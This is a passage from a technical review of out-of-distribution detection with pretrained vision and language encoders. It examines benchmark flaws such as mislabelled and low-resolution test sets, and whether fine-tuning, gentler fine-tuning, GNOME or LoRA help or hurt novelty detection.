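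The labelling errors also tend to hide improvements. Suppose a better encoder reduces the real miss rate on SSB-hard from 60% to 30%, but also recognises more of the familiar objects in mislabelled images and accepts 90% of those images instead of 70%. The measured miss rate falls only from 64% to 55%, so a gain of 30 points looks like nine. *In or Out?* describes a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A ViT recognised the oranges and accepted the picture, which counted as an error, while a ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected it, which counted as correct.

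NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is an attempt to fix this by hand. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of them from Species. The researchers checked each class against dictionaries and biological classifications, then inspected every image with a ViT's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the ImageNet classes. They removed all ambiguous cases and any image in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible. For instance, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has a class named simply "orangutan".

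They also cleaned their samples of the older datasets. On Species, this reduced a ViT's misses by 26 points with MSP and 33 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so the errors had made the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP look smaller than it was.

ImageNet-O is also limited to images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, so, as Galil and colleagues point out, results on it don't reflect how well models detect novelty in general. Comparing a pretrained model with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O will probably exaggerate the gain.

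### New classes or a new style?

Even a test set with no familiar objects may differ from ImageNet in style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove that difference by taking all novel images from ImageNet-21k, which was collected the same way as ImageNet. They dropped related classes and all living things, for which the WordNet hierarchy is unreliable. They then spent 20 hours removing classes that people might confuse with ImageNet's, as with viola and violin. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

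On this dataset, newer scores lost nearly all their advantage over MSP. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The ViM score combines features and logits. In the last column, the ID data are sketches of ImageNet classes and the OOD data are the photographs from ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
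|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Highest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |

All the figures in the last column are below 50%, so these detectors tend to score a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. Small changes to an image also raised its novelty score. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich, the classifier remained 98% confident. But ViM rated the original more familiar than 99% of the novel images, and the zoomed version more familiar than only 62%.

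They also applied the scores to networks with random weights, which have not learned any distribution. The scores still picked out blurred images as novel, while detection on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to chance. Some of the success in far-OOD detection may therefore require no learning.

None of these networks was pretrained at large scale, so the experiments show a weakness in the scores and test sets, not in pretrained encoders. Pretrained models may share the weakness, but their gain doesn't depend entirely on style, since Li and colleagues also found a gain on ImageNet-OOD.

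ImageNet-OOD controls for style, but all its classes are in ImageNet-21k. NINCO includes classes from outside ImageNet-21k, but its images come from other sources and may differ in style. Because the two benchmarks have different weaknesses, a gain on both is more convincing than a gain on only one.

### Image resolution

Images from CIFAR and SVHN (a dataset of house numbers) are 32 pixels wide, while pretrained vision models usually expect images about 224 pixels wide. Enlarging a small image doesn't add detail, so an enlarged CIFAR picture looks blurred next to a photograph that was large to begin with. A detector could separate the two by sharpness without recognising anything in either.

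In tests with CIFAR, SVHN and CelebA (photographs of faces), Barkley and colleagues removed sharpness as a cue by shrinking every image to 32 × 32 pixels, then enlarging them all to the model's input size. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CelebA as OOD data, the label-free Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of 100.0% for all three sizes of DINOv3, so sharpness was not necessary for that result.

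Resolution also can't explain the near-OOD gains that Fort and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The two datasets have the same resolution, and *OpenOOD v1.5* notes that both come from the larger Tiny Images collection, so they hardly differ in style. Class overlap remains a possible explanation, because ImageNet-21k contains many of the same kinds of object.

Resizing can also leave visible artefacts. *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes two popular OOD sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because their artefacts make detection trivial. Miyai and colleagues used LSUN-R as one of their examples of data unlike the pretraining corpus, and all their examples of that kind in the main experiments were low-resolution images. Their comparison between kinds of OOD data therefore mixes overlap with sharpness. The gap between supervised and self-supervised encoders is more reliable, because it also appeared when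 the ID data were ordinary photographs of food. (In text, length can give the source away in a similar way.)

### Choice of datasets and scores

With enough datasets and scores to choose from, a researcher can make almost any method look good. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared established scores, including MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that none was consistently best. The ranking could also change with less ID data, partly because the Mahalanobis distance needs enough examples to estimate a covariance matrix. They suggest that OOD detection may be too broad a problem for one general solution.

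*OpenOOD v1.5* tries to limit this freedom with a fixed protocol. Researchers tune their methods on OOD images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test data. If a method trains on outliers, those outliers must also come from classes that aren't in the test data. The first version of the benchmark allowed such overlap, which turned the task into ordinary classification.

No method was consistently best under the new protocol. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One method, ASH, removes many of a network's activations before computing a score.

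| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH beat MSP by more than ten points on ImageNet's far-OOD sets but by only two on its near-OOD sets, and did much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. The near-OOD figures for ImageNet are averages over NINCO and SSB-hard, so mislabelled images affect half of each average.

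The Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on ImageNet's near-OOD sets, so a comparison that used only this score would greatly overstate the benefit of pretraining. A fairer comparison uses the score that works best for each network.

### Gains that hold up on cleaner tests

With that fairer comparison, pretraining on ImageNet-21k still helps on NINCO. For the same seven architectures, it reduced misses by an average of 18 points on novel classes that appear in ImageNet-21k and 19 points on those that don't. All seven improved in both groups. Picking the best score after the test makes every network look better than it would in use, but this applies to both versions of each network. The gain can't come from mislabelled images, and exposure to the exact classes during pretraining doesn't explain it well.

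The benefit of larger frozen encoders also looks fairly secure for novel objects that resemble familiar ones, since DINOv3's scores rose with model size on both NINCO and SSB-hard. SSB-hard's mislabelled images are unlikely to have caused the improvement, because a detector that merely recognised more of the familiar objects would tend to do worse on them.

Other kinds of pretraining do less well. *In or Out?* includes an EfficientNet trained on both ImageNet and JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. It was more accurate than the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. But with the best detection score for each model, it missed 64% of the NINCO images from classes outside ImageNet-21k, compared with 50% for the ImageNet-only version. The two were about equal on the other NINCO classes.

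Zero-shot detection with CLIP loses even more of its apparent advantage. On the usual four OOD collections, MCM with a large CLIP model had done better than a fully fine-tuned ViT. On NINCO, a large CLIP model with MCM missed 56% of images from classes outside ImageNet-21k and 69% of the rest. The seven networks trained only on ImageNet missed an average of 57% and 61% with the relative Mahalanobis distance. CLIP may still be worth using because it needs no labelled images, but its good results on the older test sets don't carry over to new classes that more closely resemble the known ones.

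Even the best pretrained detector on NINCO, the ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, did poorly on some classes that people find easy. It missed 84% of the donuts, which it often misclassified as bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it classified as burritos.

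## When does fine-tuning erode detection, and when does it help?

The best detector on NINCO was a ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet, while DINOv3 and Qwen3 gave good results with frozen weights. Whether fine-tuning helps seems to depend on what makes the new inputs different. In experiments with text, fine-tuning made unseen classes from a familiar source easier to detect but text from an unfamiliar source harder to detect.

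The usual explanation for why fine-tuning can harm detection starts from a theory about accuracy. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies how well a model classifies shifted inputs from classes it knows, such as paintings of apples after training on sketches of apples. It does not study whether the model can flag such inputs.

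### Why fine-tuning changes features unevenly

The theory uses a simplified network in which every step is linear. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features $Bx$, and a "head" $v$ turns the features into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. Training minimises the squared error over $n$ examples:

$$L(v,B)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i^2,\qquad r_i=v^\top Bx_i-y_i$$

Linear probing changes only $v$. Fine-tuning changes $B$ as well, using the gradient

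$$\nabla_B L=2\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i\,v\,x_i^\top$$

Every term in this sum contains a training input. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all of them, then $x_i^\top u=0$ for every $i$, so $(\nabla_B L)\,u=0$. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change the features $Bu$, however long it runs, but it does change features in the directions that the training inputs span. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

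A small example shows how it causes errors. Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the correct output is $x_1+x_2$. The encoder computes a single feature $z=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and pretraining has already found the ideal weights, $b_1=b_2=1$. The head is a single number $v$ that starts at 0.2. All training inputs lie on the first axis, with $x_2=0$.

Linear probing raises $v$ to 1 and stops. Its predictions are then correct on both axes.

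Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. With very small steps (known as gradient flow) and training inputs of average squared size 1, they follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-2(vb_1-1)\,b_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=-2(vb_1-1)\,v$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal. This means that $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate, so $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of $0.04-1=-0.96$. Training ends when $vb_1=1$, which gives

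$$v^4+0.96\,v^2-1=0$$

The solution is $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.26$. Predictions on the first axis are now correct, since $0.79\times1.26\approx1$. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the prediction for the input (0, 1) is 0.79, which is 21% too small. The head stopped growing early because $b_1$ had grown too, and nothing made $b_2$ grow to match.

Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for larger linear networks. If the pretrained features are good and the head starts far from its best value, fine-tuning's error outside the training directions stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it.

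They also tested real networks on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on ID data, against 82.9% for linear probing, but only 59.3% on shifted data, against 66.2%. Even when they used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

Fine-tuning won on two of the ten shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which imitate the original datasets as closely as possible. It led by almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a newer study of classifiers that tell AI-written text from human text, attributes the ability to generalise to unfamiliar text generators to pretraining. Yet in that study, full fine-tuning still beat a frozen probe on four of five architectures when both used the same data.

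Deep networks also follow the linear theory only loosely. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the ID data included black bears and the shifted data included polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as the theory predicts, but only by about 11%.

### From accuracy to detection

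Poor accuracy on shifted inputs doesn't imply poor detection. A detector works when novel inputs score higher than in-distribution inputs, and distortion can raise or lower those scores.

In the same example, suppose that the ID inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 on the first axis, and a novel input lies at (0, 3). Before fine-tuning, its feature is 3 and the variance of the ID features is 1, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 9. After fine-tuning, its feature is still 3 but the ID variance has grown to $1.26^2\approx1.59$, so the squared distance falls to 5.7 and the input is harder to detect.

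Now suppose the head starts at 2 instead of 0.2. The same calculation gives $v\approx1.82$ and $b_1\approx0.55$. Predictions on the second axis are 82% too large, a much worse error than before. But the ID variance shrinks to about 0.30, so the squared distance rises to about 30. Fine-tuning has therefore made the novel input easier to detect, even though it has made the model less accurate on the second axis.

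The Mahalanobis distance is also unaffected by some changes that look drastic. If fine-tuning only stretched or rotated the feature space, the ID covariance would change to match, and every distance would stay the same. To show that distortion worsens detection, one has to show that fine-tuning shrinks the difference between novel and ID features *relative to the spread of the ID features*, or removes the difference altogether.

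There is some evidence that fine-tuning removes information. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. This raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 81.5% but lowered its average accuracy on five altered versions from 58.3% to 53.8%. The fault could have been in the head alone, as it is in the worked example, where refitting $v$ on inputs from the second axis would make predictions there exact again.

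To separate the two possibilities, Tan and colleagues saved copies of the model at several points during fine-tuning on photographs and trained a new linear classifier on labelled sketches for each copy. The accuracy of these classifiers on sketches also fell as fine-tuning went on, so the features themselves had become less useful for recognising sketches. This is closer to evidence about detection, but it is still indirect, because the information that identifies the object in a sketch may differ from the information that distinguishes a sketch from a photograph.

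### New sources and new classes in text

Chen and colleagues measured detection directly, using RoBERTa-Base with the class-wise Mahalanobis distance, once on frozen features and once after fine-tuning on the labelled ID data. Four of their tests have a mainly non-semantic shift, where the OOD text comes from a different dataset for the same task, either judging the sentiment of film reviews or recognising toxic comments. The other four have a semantic shift, with some classes of a news or dialogue dataset held out as OOD.

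Compared with using frozen features, fine-tuning lowered the average AUROC from 93.3% to 72.3% on the non-semantic shifts and raised it from 74.2% to 88.5% on the semantic shifts. The table gives the percentage of OOD texts missed in each test, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts.

| ID data | OOD data | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | 0.0 | 91.3 |
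| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 44.4 | 88.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 73.7 | 96.3 |
| News Category | Unseen news categories | 90.1 | 58.2 |
| AG News | Unseen news categories | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| ROSTD requests | Unseen requests | 31.3 | 1.1 |
| CLINC150 requests | Unseen intents | 73.3 | 12.3 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse in all four non-semantic tests and better in all four semantic ones. The nearest-neighbour score gave almost the same averages, so the pattern doesn't depend on modelling the features as Gaussian.

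The same pattern appeared with two other encoders, BERT and RoBERTa-Large. With frozen features, RoBERTa-Base missed 30% of the OOD texts with non-semantic shifts, RoBERTa-Large 59% and BERT 61%. After fine-tuning, all three missed between 81% and 85% of these texts, so RoBERTa-Base lost nearly all of its advantage. The fine-tuned encoders also performed alike on semantic shifts, where each missed between 33% and 35% of the OOD texts.

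The benefit of fine-tuning on new classes is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the frozen baseline was weak. Chen and colleagues used the features of a single token at the start of each text. When they instead averaged the features of all tokens in the first and last layers, the frozen detector's misses on semantic shifts fell from 70.7% to 47.5%. The fine-tuned detector missed 33.9%, so its lead shrank from 37 points to 14. Averaging modestly increased the frozen detector's misses on non-semantic shifts, from 29.9% to 36.0%.

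### Which cues disappear

The largest change in the table is for SST-2 against IMDB, where the detector went from missing almost no out-of-distribution reviews to missing 91% of them. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews only 19, so length alone nearly separates the two datasets. But length is a poor predictor of whether a review is positive, so training on sentiment labels does not reward the network for retaining information about it.

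Chen and colleagues tested whether this information fades during fine-tuning. They took copies of RoBERTa at successive points while fine-tuning it on SST-2, and trained separate classifiers on each copy's features to predict sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both properties became harder to predict as fine-tuning continued. Over the same period, the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews gradually fell, while accuracy on SST-2 tended to rise.

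This is a correlation, and many other properties of the features change during fine-tuning. Training methods meant to preserve the pretrained features recovered part of the lost detection performance, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

SST-2 and IMDB reviews differ so much in length that frozen features separate them unusually easily, so fine-tuning compares unusually badly on this test. Fine-tuning also hurt detection outside film reviews. When the ID data were tweets and the OOD data were Wikipedia comments, it doubled the miss rate from 44% to 88%.

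### One cluster or many

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* compares frozen and fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on eight pairs of datasets with a change of domain, where the ID and OOD texts come from different sources. Seven pairs use posts from 20 Newsgroups as ID data, with OOD data such as image captions, news and requests to a dialogue system. The eighth uses IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD.

A detector using the Mahalanobis distance on frozen features reached an AUROC of at least 99.0% on all eight pairs and missed at most 1.2% of the OOD texts. After ordinary fine-tuning, it missed 9% to 29% of them on the seven newsgroup pairs and 62% on IMDB against SST-2.

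The seven newsgroup pairs contain new classes as well as a new source, and frozen features still did better, so having new classes isn't enough for fine-tuning to help. In Chen and colleagues' semantic tests, by contrast, the new classes come from the same dataset as the familiar ones.

The paper includes one test of this kind, with some categories of a news dataset as ID data and the others as OOD data. Here the frozen detector had an AUROC of only 55.0%, barely better than chance, and fine-tuning raised it to 87.7%. Some of the frozen detector's weakness came from the score, since the nearest-neighbour distance got 81.6% from the same frozen features and 92.5% after fine-tuning. (The paper gives identical figures for ordinary and contrastive fine-tuning in this test, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

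As fine-tuning continued, detection also worsened on one test and improved on another. For newsgroup posts against RTE sentence pairs, the frozen model had an AUROC of 100%. A variant that first continued masked-word training on the newsgroup posts, then fine-tuned on their labels, had 95.5% after one pass through the labelled data and 91.9% after ten, so more than half of the loss had occurred by the end of the first pass. On the news categories, fine-tuning improved detection with every training objective tested. Stopping early is a reasonable compromise when the domain may change, but it gives up some of the improvement in detecting new classes.

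The researchers explain both results by the arrangement of the features. They measured the average angle between the class centres, and between each text and its own class centre:

| ID data | Model | Between class centres | From a text to its class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Frozen | 1.5° | 4.3° |
| 20 Newsgroups | Fine-tuned for one pass | 91.0° | 19.6° |
| News Category | Frozen | 3.1° | 9.2° |
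| News Category | Fine-tuned for one pass | 88.7° | 33.9° |

In the frozen model, all the classes overlap in one narrow cluster. Distance from this cluster makes it easy to detect texts from other domains, which lie outside it, but can't reveal texts from an unseen class in the same domain, which lie inside it. Fine-tuning splits the cluster into separate class clusters that point in very different directions. This can separate the unseen class from the known ones, but texts from other domains tend to end up between the class clusters they most resemble, which makes them harder to detect by distance.

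In Chen and colleagues' explanation, fine-tuning discards the cues that reveal a new source, whereas under the cluster explanation those cues might survive in an arrangement that distance scores can't use well. The probing results favour at least some loss of information, though both effects could be present. If a linear classifier trained on the fine-tuned features could separate ID from OOD texts where the distance score failed, the arrangement would be the main cause of the failure.

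Freezing the encoder isn't a complete solution for text, because the system usually has to perform a task as well as detect out-of-distribution inputs. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* reports that linear probing, which keeps the encoder frozen, reached only 61% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, whereas full fine-tuning reached 86% within ten.

### Why fine-tuning helps with close image classes

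Fine-tuning also helped on images when the new classes came from a familiar source, as it had with the unseen news categories. It raised the Mahalanobis AUROC of Ren and colleagues' ViT by 27 points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, two datasets with the same resolution and nearly the same style.

One explanation fits the image and text results fairly well. Training on class labels clusters each class more tightly and moves the classes apart, which exposes unseen classes that would otherwise overlap with known ones. The same training discards cues that don't help predict the labels, including those that would reveal a new source.

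Suppose a frozen encoder has one axis for topic and one for style, and the features of each class have a standard deviation of 1 on both. A text on a new topic lies 2 units from the nearest class centre along the topic axis, a squared distance of 4. A text in a new style lies 4 units away along the style axis, a squared distance of 16, so it is easier to detect.

Fine-tuning then reduces the standard deviation on the topic axis to 0.4, while the new topic stays 2 units away, so its squared distance rises to $2^2/0.4^2=25$. On the style axis, the difference shrinks from 4 to 0.5, but random variation keeps the standard deviation at 0.5. The squared distance falls to 1, so the new style now looks ordinary.

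If this account is right, the harm should depend on what the training objective rewards. Experiments by Xu and colleagues, which Barkley and colleagues reproduce for comparison, provide a test. Xu's team adapted BERT without class labels, by continuing masked-word training on the ID texts and by training it to tell those texts from an auxiliary dataset. With both methods together, the AUROC rose from 93.3% to 98.1% for film reviews against text from other sources, and from 76.7% to 82.1% on CLINC150. Updating the weights therefore doesn't always harm detection under a change of source. An objective that rewards telling sources apart encourages the network to keep the cues that distinguish them.

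The number of classes should matter too. A network that has to separate twenty topics must keep more information than one that only has to separate positive from negative reviews, which can discard almost everything else. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, fine-tuning increased misses from nearly zero to an average of 19% on the pairs with twenty newsgroup classes, and to 62% on the pair with two sentiment classes. This fits the explanation, but is only suggestive because the datasets differ in other ways. The number of classes may also explain part of the contrast Chen and colleagues found, since their film-review tests have two classes and some of their semantic tests have many.

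The results on bacterial DNA sequences fit this account less well. The performance of Ren and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector peaked early in fine-tuning and ended little better than chance, even though the unknown bacteria were new classes of the same kind of data, a case where fine-tuning should have helped. A likely reason is that the patterns separating the ten known classes weren't the ones that distinguished the unknown classes from them. Sharper boundaries between known classes help detect a new class only if it differs from them in ways that training on the labels leads the network to represent. That is plausible for CIFAR-10's trucks and deer after training on CIFAR-100's vehicles and mammals, but it may not hold for other data.

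### Recent encoders

The text results come from RoBERTa and BERT, which are old and small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues tested a newer image encoder, DINOv2, before and after fine-tuning it on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of OOD images missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. In the frozen columns, MSP uses a classifier trained on the frozen features.

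| OOD images | Nearest neighbour, frozen | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | MSP, frozen | MSP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 25.0 |
| Places | 42.8 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 57.1 |
| SUN | 36.0 | 36.4 | 49.5 | 53.7 |
| Textures | 35.3 | 28.0 | 52.3 | 48.8 |
| Average | 29.3 | 28.3 | 40.9 | 46.1 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that detection got worse on three of the four datasets, and they attribute this to a loss of general features. With the nearest-neighbour score, though, two of the three declines are about half a point. The improvement on textures outweighs all of them, so average misses actually fell slightly, while the average AUROC fell by half a point at most. The fairest reading is a tie. Confidence suffered more, with average misses up by about five points, mostly because of iNaturalist. (The paper prints a fine-tuned MSP average of 48.1%, which doesn't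 match its own four results.)

At least two things could explain why the damage was so much milder than in text. Telling a thousand classes apart requires many distinctions, which leaves fewer cues for fine-tuning to discard. The fine-tuning was also fairly gentle, since Zhao and colleagues first trained the classifier alone for three passes through the data. In the worked example, a head that starts at its correct value of 1 produces no error on the training data, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

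How far fine-tuning moves the weights generally seems to affect detection. For example, Müller and Hein's ViTs were much worse at rejecting synthetic noise images after fine-tuning at a high learning rate.

The improvement on textures does not fit the simple account well. Close-up photographs of surfaces differ from ImageNet pictures in much more than class, so fine-tuning should make them harder to detect, as it did with text from new sources. The distinction between new classes and new sources may be less clear for photographs, because texture also helps in recognising objects. The comparison also includes no near-OOD set, although the older image experiments suggest that fine-tuning should help most on such sets.

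Frozen encoders have caught up considerably with fine-tuned models on close image classes. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the large frozen DINOv3 came within two points of Fort and colleagues' best fine-tuned transformer, so fine-tuning is no longer necessary for a good result on this test. But the comparison is between a newer frozen model and an older fine-tuned one, so we can't tell from it whether fine-tuning DINOv3 would raise or lower its score.

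For text, Barkley and colleagues go further and conclude that label-free detectors on strong frozen models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. Their comparison doesn't support this for user requests, because its only fine-tuned models, the adapted versions of BERT, used no class labels. Those models reached at most 82.1% on CLINC150, while the largest frozen Qwen3 reached 90.3%. In Podolskiy and colleagues' 2021 experiments, RoBERTa fine-tuned on the intent labels reached 98.4% on what appears to be the same test data, with less than a tenth of that Qwen3 model's parameters.

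## Which ways of adapting a model keep its ability to detect novelty?

Operators usually want a fine-tuned model's accuracy and a frozen model's sensitivity to unfamiliar sources. Researchers have tried to get both by fine-tuning more gently, running the original model alongside the adapted one, training only a few parameters, and averaging or constraining the weights. For text, the evidence is strongest for running both models, although most of the other methods haven't been tested in the same way.

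### Gentler fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tried three gentler ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-Base on their eight text tests:

- Linear probing followed by fine-tuning, which Kumar and colleagues had proposed, trains the head on frozen features before it trains the whole network. The head then starts with smaller errors, so the features should change less.
- A faster head learns at ten times the rate of the encoder and so absorbs more of the error itself.
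- RecAdam is an optimiser that penalises weights for moving away from their pretrained values. The penalty dominates at first and fades as training goes on.

In the earlier two-axis example, ordinary fine-tuning left predictions on the untrained axis 21% too small. Making the head learn ten times as fast should reduce this error to 4%. In that case, $v^2/10-b_1^2$ stays constant during training, which ends at $v\approx0.96$ and $b_1\approx1.04$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the novel input at (0, 3) is then 8.3, compared with 9 before fine-tuning and 5.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. Linear probing before fine-tuning does even better here, because it leaves fine-tuning nothing to change.

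Real text classifiers improved much less. The table gives the average percentage of OOD texts missed at the usual 95% threshold in the four tests with new sources and the four with new classes. It also includes the margin-based contrastive loss of Zhou and colleagues and GNOME, which combines a frozen and a fine-tuned model.

| Detector | New sources | New classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 29.9 | 70.7 | 50.3 |
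| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| RecAdam | 78.4 | 33.1 | 55.8 |
| Faster head | 76.2 | 31.6 | 53.9 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 60.3 | 41.6 | 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning with margin loss | 51.7 | 37.6 | 44.6 |
| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 | 36.5 |

Probing before fine-tuning recovered about 40% of what fine-tuning had lost on new sources, but it lowered the score on new classes by almost eight points. The faster head and RecAdam improved both scores slightly, so they look worth using, but neither comes close to solving the problem.

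The experiments probably didn't match the example because a linear classifier fits frozen RoBERTa features badly, as its low accuracy in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* showed. Fine-tuning therefore still has many errors to remove after probing, and it removes them by changing the features. Probing first may work better with encoders whose frozen features already suit the task. Zhao and colleagues trained the head first with DINOv2, which could be one reason fine-tuning did so little harm to its nearest-neighbour detection, but they didn't report a version without that stage.

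The margin loss worked better than probing first on both kinds of shift. Its accuracy (or F1 score, for toxic comments) also stayed within about 0.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning on all nine datasets. The three gentler methods probably reduce task performance only slightly, because they all still train the whole network on the labels, but this is not based on measurements.

### Keeping both models

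The frozen model detects new sources and the fine-tuned model detects new classes, so Chen and colleagues simply use both. Their score, GNOME, averages the class-wise Mahalanobis distances $M_{\text{pre}}$ in the frozen feature space and $M_{\text{ft}}$ in the fine-tuned one, after putting them on the same scale:

$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=\frac12\left(\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

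The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ of the two distances come from ID validation texts, so the method needs no OOD examples.

Suppose that ID texts have a mean distance of 800 and a standard deviation of 50 in the frozen space, and a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 200 in the fine-tuned space. A text from a new source has distances of 1,000 and 600, so it is four standard deviations above the mean in the frozen space and exactly at the mean in the fine-tuned space. If the two distances vary independently, the plain average of the raw distances is only about one standard deviation above its ID mean, because the fine-tuned distances vary much more. GNOME's score is 2.8 standard deviations above its ID mean. This is still lower than the frozen detector's four because GNOME also averages in the fine-tuned distance, which does not separate this text from ID texts.

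GNOME was somewhat worse than the frozen detector on new sources and somewhat worse than the fine-tuned detector on new classes, but it had by far the best average. When the texts came from different tasks, so both the classes and the source changed, it missed 13.0%, compared with 17.9% for the frozen detector and 32.3% for the fine-tuned one.

Without the rescaling, the miss rate rose from 36.9% to 44.0% on new sources but fell from 36.1% to 33.3% on new classes. Combining five fine-tuned models barely helped (the average miss rate was 55.4%), so the gain comes from combining different kinds of features, not from the extra computation.

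GNOME's lead is partly due to a weak frozen baseline. Averaging features over all tokens cut the frozen detector's average miss rate from 50.3% to 41.8%, but GNOME's only from 36.5% to 35.9%, so GNOME's lead shrank from 14 points to six. GNOME also can't supply cues that the frozen model lacks. With BERT, frozen features missed 61% of texts from new sources, and GNOME missed 65%.

Joining or averaging the two models' feature vectors, instead of combining their scores, increased misses on new classes by about 20 points. For images, however, *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes concatenating the original and fine-tuned features, then applying a nearest-neighbour score or a score based on logits. Since the data and scores differ, the two choices may both be reasonable, but combining scores seems safer unless a test on the task favours combining features.

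GNOME leaves the fine-tuned classifier unchanged, so it doesn't reduce task accuracy, but it requires storing the original model and running every input through both. The formula doesn't require the frozen encoder to be the model the classifier was fine-tuned from. Barkley and colleagues found in 2026 that larger frozen encoders usually detect close novelties better, so pairing a newer encoder with an older classifier is a promising variation. Chen and colleagues, however, paired each model only with its own original.

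### Training a few parameters in a language model

Another approach leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small addition. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a product of two thin matrices to a pretrained weight matrix:

$$W'=W+AB,\qquad A\in\mathbb R^{h\times r},\quad B\in\mathbb R^{r\times k}$$

With $h=k=4{,}096$ and $r=8$, the addition has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into the network. Prefix tuning gives every attention layer a few trainable vectors, which act like extra words at the start of the text.

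*Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on six GPT-style models. One test used CLINC150, and the other used Banking77, a set of requests to a bank, with some of its 77 intents held out as OOD. The table gives the energy score's AUROC in percent. The three light methods train 1% as many parameters as the model has.

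| Method | CLINC150, GPT-2 Small | CLINC150, GPT-J | Banking77, GPT-2 Small | Banking77, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.0 | 91.9 | 73.0 | 89.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.8 | 98.4 | 90.1 | 93.7 |
| LoRA | 96.1 | 98.5 | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| Adapters | 95.8 | 98.5 | 91.3 | 95.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 97.0 | 98.6 | 92.1 | 94.4 |

On Banking77, LoRA and adapters beat full fine-tuning with all six models. On CLINC150, full fine-tuning beat both methods with most of the GPT-2 models and tied with them on GPT-J. Most of these differences are small. Increasing the share of parameters that LoRA trains from 0.1% to 1% alone changed its CLINC150 result with GPT-J by 0.7 points. Prefix tuning was less reliable. With GPT-Neo, it reached only 89% to 90% on CLINC150, compared with 98% for full fine-tuning.

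Cho and colleagues conclude that the light methods also beat fine-tuning on task accuracy when the model is large enough, but they don't give the accuracies. For small models, the choice of score mattered more than the method. With LoRA on GPT-2 Small, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 77.6% on CLINC150, far below the energy score's 95.8%. With GPT-J, the two scores' AUROCs were within a point.

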